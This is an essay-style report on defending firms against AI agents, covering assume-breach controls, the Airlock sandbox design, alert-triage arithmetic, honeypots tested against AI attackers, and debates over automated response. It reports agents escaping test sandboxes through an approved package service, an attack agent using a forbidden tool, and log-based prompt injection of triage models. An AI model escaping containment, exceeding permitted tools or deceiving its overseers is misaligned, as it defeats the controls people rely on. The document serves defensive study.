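An AI agent at the firm is more like Philip Cummings, the help-desk worker who sold credit reports, than an outside hacker. It has legitimate access, which it may misuse because of a prompt injection or because it pursues its task too single-mindedly. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar advises companies to "assume breach" of the model itself and use controls outside the model to limit the damage. He cites research in which human attackers got past all 12 prompt-injection defences tested.

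Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) applies the same idea to identity and access, calling for identities based on cryptographic keys and permissions limited to one task. At the firm, the agent that emails customers about late orders gets its own account, so the logs show what it did and the firm can shut it off without stopping other agents. The account can read the late orders and write to those customers, and it expires when the job is done. OpenAI's test runs, by contrast, shared one credential for the package service.

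The agent also doesn't need the password to the email system. It can send its request to a program outside the sandbox, which adds the password and passes the request on, so the agent has no password to leak. But McKerchar warns that if the agent can choose the destination, it may get the program to send the password to an attacker's server. He prefers tools that offer a fixed set of operations, such as sending a late-order notice to a given customer, with the outside program deciding where the request goes and what it contains.

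This reduces flexibility, because somebody has to build a tool for every new kind of job. The agent can also still misuse the operations it has. It could send every late customer the same notice a hundred times, so the firm needs a limit on volume as well.

McKerchar would require a person to approve irreversible actions and any change to the agent's own permissions, but nothing else, because people who have to approve everything stop reading the requests. Monitoring of models is imperfect, so the limits on an agent should hold even when no monitor raises an alarm.

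Some people object that a capable enough model will eventually find a weakness in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base, but argues that OpenAI's containment failed because the system broke well-known rules of secure design.

That is a fair answer to the claim that the incident proved containment impossible. But a design that followed the rules might still have failed, because the agents also found previously unknown flaws in the package service. The paper concedes that containment is hard to build and check when it depends on large, general-purpose services. One response is to give the agent as little software to attack as possible.

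### Airlock

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) takes this approach. Its design assumes that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the operating system of the virtual machine around it. A second virtual machine checks everything the agent asks for. The processor's hardware isolates the two virtual machines from each other and from the host computer, so the design is meant to work even if an attacker controls the host and its hypervisor.

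The agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own. Every file and network request goes to the second machine, called the Airlock machine, which checks it against a policy the user has set. The agent receives only fake credentials, and the Airlock machine replaces them with the real ones in requests the policy allows.

The researchers state what the design depends on and what remains if some of it fails.

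| What goes wrong | What the design still protects |
|---|---|
| An attacker controls the agent's machine, including its operating system | The policy, the real credentials and the log |
| An attacker also controls the host | The same, though the host can delay or stop the work and may exchange hidden signals with the agent |
| The agent finds a network route around the Airlock machine | The real credentials |
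| An attacker controls the Airlock machine | The log up to that moment |
| The processor's hardware or firmware fails | No guarantee |

The log survives because the Airlock machine keeps a copy in an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection can't open until the ledger has recorded it. Other activity, such as opening a file, can go ahead before the ledger records it, so an attacker who took over the Airlock machine could erase the last few seconds of those records.

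All this slows an agent only slightly. Over 12 tasks, each repeated six times, the average time per task rose from 85.7 seconds to 91.4, or to 95.0 with the ledger. Local processing took a third longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the AI model. The connection between the agent and the software that checks its requests carried 51 to 70% less data per second, which would matter more for jobs that move large files.

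These times are approximate because no commercial processor with the necessary features was available, so the researchers used a development board that imitates them in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. They measured Airlock's speed but not its security, which they argue for from its design. A capable attacker might still prove that argument wrong.

The trusted base is also large. The team added about 12,600 lines of code, but the Airlock machine also runs a full Linux system, which is far larger. The agent's machine runs the same version of Linux, so a flaw that lets the agent take over its own machine probably exists in the Airlock machine too. The agent could exploit it there only through the two narrow channels that carry file and network requests. This design relies on limited contact to keep one flaw from compromising both machines, whereas Castro and Liskov's relies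 on running different software on each machine.

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of services the policy allows. Airlock would not have stopped agents from going through an approved package service like OpenAI's, so whoever writes the policy has to treat every approved service as part of the trusted base.

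## Automated defence and the dispute over changing the principle

Even with limits such as Airlock's, an account or AI agent keeps the access its job requires, and an attacker can misuse that access until somebody notices. In June and July 2026, software at OpenAI and Hugging Face raised alerts that staff misjudged or left unanswered. Several security companies propose letting software handle more of the response, and some also say that "assume breach" needs amending or replacing.

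### What a firm can automate

Sorting alerts is an obvious task to automate first, because most firms have more alerts than their staff can read. *After Mythos*, a white paper by Andress, Bennett and dozens of other security executives, describes a typical arrangement in which cheap AI models read the many routine alerts, other software combines the related ones, and a more capable model examines what remains.

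Software can also disconnect a machine from the network, or revoke a credential and end every session that uses it. Neither action requires AI. Many companies already have playbooks, which are scripts that run when a particular alert arrives. Bianco, in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, recommends using these scripts for the response and keeping AI agents for the investigation, at least of less serious incidents. Managers would decide in advance what the scripts may do. A person would supervise the scripts and could override them, but would no longer approve each step.

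Deception is easy to automate because a trap needs no attention until someone touches it. Common traps are honeypots, which are fake systems, and honeytokens, which are fake credentials. The firm with 200 staff could leave a honeytoken on its web server. No employee has a reason to use it, so any attempt to log in with it is almost certainly hostile. Bianco expects AI agents to set off more of these traps than human attackers do, because the agents search so thoroughly.

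A firm can also have AI agents attack its own controls continually. Andress and colleagues write that containment nobody has tested at machine speed is "a hypothesis, not a control". An agent could try every night to reach the firm's database from the web server, and would find the exception that a hurried administrator added that afternoon. These tests also show what share of known attacks the monitoring catches, which the firm can't learn from real intrusions because it doesn't know how many it missed. The testing agent also needs strict confinement, as the sandbox incidents of 2026 showed.

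### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Suppose the firm's systems record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are hostile. A detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 true alarms and 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take 168 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

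The detector is accurate, but attacks are so rare that its false alarms outnumber the attacks it catches. Catching every attack would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise that share to about 9%.

This is why sorting matters so much. Suppose an AI model reviews the alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, but also 5% of the real ones by mistake. That leaves about ten false alarms and nine real ones, which one analyst can check in a morning, but the model dismisses a real alarm every two days on average. These figures also assume that whatever misled the detector doesn't mislead the model. An attacker could try to mislead the model with a prompt injection, by putting text into a log that causes it to label the event harmless.

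Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* argues that errors hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose AI fails 95% of the time can still succeed, but a 5% error rate is too high for a defender. In the firm's case, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 50,000 false alarms a day.

Fast, broad attacks raise the share of alarms that are real. If an agent trying many routes causes 1,000 hostile events in a day instead of ten, the same detector raises 990 true alarms alongside its 1,000 false ones, so about half are real. This makes the intruder easier to find, as long as someone checks the alarms before the attack finishes. The firm doesn't get this advantage when an attacker uses AI to work patiently.

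### When to act without asking a person

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. Let C be the cost of shutting something down needlessly, and L the loss that a shutdown averts if the attack is real, after allowing for the disruption. Waiting has an expected cost of pL, and isolating the machine has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Isolating is cheaper when pL is larger than (1 − p)C, which means when

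p > C/(C + L).

Suppose needlessly disconnecting an employee's laptop costs $250 in lost work, and isolating a compromised one averts a loss of $50,000. Disconnection is justified if the alarm has more than a 0.5% chance of being real, so a 1% chance is enough. Taking down the website for four hours costs $20,000 if the alarm is false and averts a loss of $500,000 if it is real. The threshold is then 3.8%, so an alarm with a 1% chance of being real doesn't justify taking the website down.

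L includes only what the firm would lose by waiting for a person to check the alarm. Suppose an administrator can do that within half an hour. If a slow intruder on the laptop would do $1,000 of damage in that time, the threshold is 20%, and the software should usually wait for her. If a fast intruder would do the full $50,000 of damage, the threshold is 0.5%. The threshold falls because waiting costs more, even though the alarm is no more reliable.

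Reversible actions have a lower threshold because mistakes cost less. If the firm can bring its website back after six minutes instead of four hours, a needless shutdown costs about $500 and the threshold falls from 3.8% to 0.1%. Disconnecting a machine or suspending an account is easy to undo, but a person should decide whether to wipe a server, because wiping is hard to undo and may destroy evidence.

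The rule can mislead when a firm applies it to one alarm at a time. If all the firm's 1,000 daily false alarms concerned laptops, the average employee would lose the use of theirs five times a day, at a total cost of $250,000. The ten real alarms might all belong to one intrusion, so the firm would avert the $50,000 loss only once. Dividing that loss among the ten alarms reduces L to $5,000 and raises the threshold to 4.8%. Automatic isolation is therefore worthwhile only after sorting, which raises the share of alarms that are real from 1% to about half.

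### How attackers could exploit automatic responses

An attacker who learns what triggers a shutdown can trigger it on purpose. Fifty provoked shutdowns a day, at six minutes each, would keep the firm's website offline for five hours. If the firm suspends any account after a suspicious login, an attacker could lock out both administrators just before the real attack. Because the attacker can choose the moment when a shutdown does the most harm, C can be higher than the average for accidental shutdowns.

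The firm could limit the number of automatic shutdowns per day, but the attacker might use up the limit before attacking. Narrower responses are safer, since blocking one visitor's session does little harm if the alarm is false. An emergency administrator account that the software can't suspend keeps the staff from being locked out, but it must be very well protected because it is exempt from the automatic defences.

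The risk is greater when the software can change more. Andress and colleagues describe AI agents that write a fix for the flaw behind an incident and install it before a person responds. Such an agent needs permission to alter live systems, which they say makes it a high-value target for manipulation. They would restrict it like any other privileged agent.

Attackers can also tell from being isolated that they have been noticed. CERT NZ advises finding everything an attacker can access before removing them, but a fast attacker may finish the attack during that search. Defenders can use deception to avoid this problem, moving the attacker to a fake system without revealing the detection.

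### A honeypot with a copy behind it

Roh, Ryu and colleagues tested this approach in November on web applications with known flaws (*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, 2026). Before each attack, an AI agent read the application's code and predicted where an attacker would strike. Another agent then planned lures such as fake pages and honeytokens. Planning typically cost a little over $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application.

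During the attack, a router running ordinary fixed code monitored the visitor's actions. If the visitor used a honeytoken, opened a decoy or attacked one of the predicted weak points, the router sent all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which held a fake secret. Roh and colleagues compared this static plan with no defence and with an augmented version, in which an AI model added lures during the attack and the router had extra rules for recognising attackers.

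The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX by late August, and its author withdrew it in October. The table shows how many of the real applications each attacker broke into.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Static plan | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
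| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The Opus 4.8 results are biased in the defence's favour, because the researchers designed it using observations of that model on those tasks. The new tasks are a fairer test. The results of zero break-ins are also uncertain. Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs against the static plan on the original tasks were valid, mainly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven of the others. Across both sets of tasks, ARTEX had 30 valid runs against the static plan on applications it could break into when they were undefended. It succeeded in none of these runs, which is compatible with a true break-in rate of up to 11.6%.

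On the new tasks, ARTEX succeeded 15 times with no defence and 12 times against the static plan, but all 12 of those successes were on the copy. The router typically identified ARTEX in under 27 seconds. In Schwartau's terms, detection and response together took less than half a minute, and neither a person nor an AI model had to make a decision during the attack.

The defence depended partly on the attacker exploring. Only 22 of the 39 static plans for the original tasks included the real flaw among their predicted weak points. In six cases where the plan missed a flaw that ARTEX could exploit, the router caught ARTEX only because ARTEX first touched a lure or attacked somewhere else. In one of them, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to a nonexistent page before opening a decoy. An attacker who had already found the flaw in a copy of the code, as Adam Kues's agents did with WordPress,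 could go straight to it.

Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking a visitor at the same moment, so their study doesn't establish that deception works better. They mention an earlier system, AgentTrap, which placed lures beside the real flaw but left the flaw reachable. It reduced attackers' success only from 95.8% to 79.2%. The two tests differed, but the comparison suggests that cutting off access to the real application matters more than the bait.

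Deception can also give attackers false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those 30, it called another item a decoy in its report. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Bianco argues that deception exploits AI agents' lack of intuition, but these results suggest that this depends on the agent.

False alarms are the biggest unknown. A program imitating an ordinary visitor browsed the applications in 117 runs, and the router never misclassified it as an attacker. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6%, or 260 customers a day on a site with 10,000 daily visitors. The program followed links but didn't log in, search or upload anything. The router also never moves anyone back, so a misclassified customer could keep placing orders in a fake shop. Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep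 a way of moving such customers back.

In the study, the router could treat each attacker as a single visitor. A real router would have to recognise attackers by session or address, and one who changed identity would appear to be a new visitor. Hugging Face described its intruder as a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which would make such an attacker hard to recognise.

### Refused requests and hurried updates

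Hugging Face first tried to analyse its July intrusion with leading commercial AI models, using their developers' online services. The work involved submitting large amounts of the attacker's commands and code, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

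The attackers faced no such obstacle, since OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. Hugging Face stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. It advises choosing and testing a local model before an incident. That is easier for an AI company with its own hardware than for a firm with 200 staff.

The refusals affected an investigation, and Hugging Face doesn't say they delayed containment of the attack. But a firm that uses a hosted model to sort alerts automatically could hit the same filters during an intrusion. It could also lose access to the model by disconnecting the wrong part of its network. The automatic system therefore needs a fallback, such as a fixed script that disconnects the affected machine when the model doesn't answer.

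Updating faster also carries risk, because an update can break the system it protects. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that organisations were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, a rush that can itself cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

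That attribution covers only one of the outages. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, and Microsoft said its outage didn't stem from AI. The week's outages are therefore weak evidence about how often hurried updates cause failures, though the NSA case shows that even a security agency can get a hurried update wrong.

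Installing an update quickly involves the same trade-off as isolating a machine, where C is the outage and L is the averted break-in. F5 (2026), a company that sells protection for web applications, says most organisations patch slowly because they are weighing security against uptime and regulation, not because they lack discipline. Andress and colleagues favour speed, citing organisations that require browser updates within two days and operating system updates within five. They also want a tested way to undo an update that goes wrong, which lowers C here too.

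### Three positions on the principle

Goldfarb (2026) argues in *AI Has Changed Attack Speed, Not Security Fundamentals* that the advice still holds. He discusses virtual patching, in which a filter in front of a vulnerable program blocks attacks on a known flaw until a real fix is ready. He argues that even this amounts to defence in depth and strong application security. Dark Reading's *Joshua Goldfarb* lists him as a field security chief at F5. A month before his article appeared, F5 announced products that it said would make virtual patching faster.

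Kudelski Security, which sells security services, makes the same case more broadly, saying that AI makes the fundamentals more important. According to Security Magazine, AI-driven attacks still depend on familiar gaps such as weak passwords, excessive permissions and poorly separated networks, and organisations keep getting breached because they never fully implement basic controls.

This position assumes that defenders can limit the harm, and the 2026 incidents support that assumption well. At Hugging Face, an account with far too many rights gave access to several clusters at once. Anthropic found no entirely new technique in the criminal operations it studied. The OpenAI agents' zero-days support the assumption less clearly, since even diligent defenders had no update to install. Still, withholding a permission or closing a network route would have limited what the agents could do with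 those flaws.

If organisations have failed for decades to implement the basics, as Security Magazine itself says, telling them to execute better may be correct but not much of a plan. Andress and colleagues, who also want firms to design for breach, say that dividing a network into very small segments takes several years and that most organisations won't finish in time.

But automation isn't quick to adopt either. Splunk estimates that an enterprise needs months to more than a year, and six figures or more, to deploy AI tools, while an attacker needs an afternoon to a few days and a few hundred dollars. Andress and colleagues polled 52 security leaders, who rated their organisations' readiness for attackers with the newest models at 4 out of 10 on average. Their group develops a certification standard for AI agents, so it has an interest in finding a gap in readiness. For the firm with 200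 staff, blocking the web server from reaching the backups might take one afternoon, and it should do that before it buys AI tools.

Bianco, who works at Cisco's security research group, Talos, wants to change "assume breach" to "assume AI breach". Cisco owns Splunk, which published his article and sells software that detects attacks and automates the response. He argues that "assume breach" relied on the adversary being human. If an attack takes minutes, an alert that arrives an hour later is useless, however accurate it is. He accepts the intruder's dilemma, the idea that every step inside a network gives defenders a chance to notice the intruder, but says this helps only defenders who can act at machine speed.

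He disputes the premise that defenders can act before the attacker finishes. He thinks it fails with human analysts but can hold again with automated ones. The honeypot study gives him limited support, since fixed rules there responded in under half a minute. OpenAI's alert of June 27 supports part of his proposal for a different reason. The staff had plenty of time to act but decided to let the test continue. A rule agreed beforehand to stop any test caught probing the internal network would have ended that run.

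Another of Bianco's arguments is weaker now than when he made it. He says that publishing an attacker's tools and techniques permanently destroys the attacker's investment in them. That was a serious setback when people had to write the replacements. AI agents can now write them, as they did for the Russian espionage group, so attackers can recover with much less effort.

Bianco also describes the old approach as trusting the perimeter and building detection and response around it. Many companies do something similar, but Kindervag, the Jericho Forum and the NSA all rejected the trusted perimeter. Like them, Bianco ends up advising defenders to assume that their response will sometimes be too slow and to rely on segmentation and least privilege to contain the attacker.

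The most ambitious proposal is "assume autonomy", from Rik Ferguson of Forescout, which sells automated security, network segmentation, and threat detection and response. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) credits "assume breach" with reshaping security around surviving compromise, but says leaders must now rethink authority, oversight and recovery before machine-speed decisions outpace human control. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* argues more fully that "assume breach" depends on having time to validate an alarm, escalate it and decide, so security teams should instead design for attackers and defenders who both act through autonomous systems.

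Forescout's research lab found in 2025 that 55% of AI models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop working exploits. In 2026, every model it studied completed the research, and half could produce working exploits on their own. These results strengthen the premise that prevention eventually fails. However, they don't measure how quickly an attacker moves after getting in, and the complaint about validating and escalating depends on that speed.

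Ferguson's more useful contribution is a set of four conditions for letting the defender's own software act alone: context, constraint, reversibility and transparency. The first three fit the isolation rule closely. Context means knowing what a machine does and what depends on it, which is necessary for estimating C or L. Constraint limits the C that a mistake can cause, and reversibility reduces it. Transparency means that people can see why the software acted. It is outside the formula, but people need it to correct a bad estimate.

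Computer Weekly also warns that an analyst who approves automated decisions without understanding them is a liability rather than a safeguard. Claude Code users paid less attention the more requests they saw, which suggests that this is a real problem.

### Whether the principle is in dispute

Supporters of "assume autonomy" would keep "assume breach" alongside it. Forescout says "assume breach" remains valid but is no longer sufficient, and Ferguson told EM360Tech in June 2026 that zero trust is "still indispensable". Computer Weekly rightly warns that an insider may now be any software with permissions and the ability to act, which includes the defender's own agents. A firm that assumes compromise would reach the same conclusion by asking what an attacker could do after taking over its automatic defences.

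The claim that "assume breach" presumes time to decide is true of the monitoring and incident response that Microsoft built around the slogan, but not of the design rule. When a firm denies its website's account permission to export the customer table, nobody has to validate or escalate anything for the restriction to work. Goldfarb, Bianco and Ferguson would all keep that restriction. Bianco and Ferguson object to responding at human pace, and Goldfarb concedes in the headline that attacks have become faster.

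There is still disagreement about where to spend additional security money. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that responding faster may reduce risk more than a small improvement to any single barrier, but it considers removing attack paths more effective still. In other guidance, it describes barriers as a way to gain time until defenders who are good with AI can match attackers' speed. That makes barriers sound like a stopgap, which is fair only for those that merely delay an attacker.

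Automation is most valuable where the firm can't remove an attacker's route, as with the website's lookups of single customer records. If an attacker copies one record a second, the firm would lose about 27 records if it responded as quickly as the honeypot router did, and 86,400 if it took 24 hours. The smaller loss is possible only because the firm had already removed the permission to export the whole table at once.
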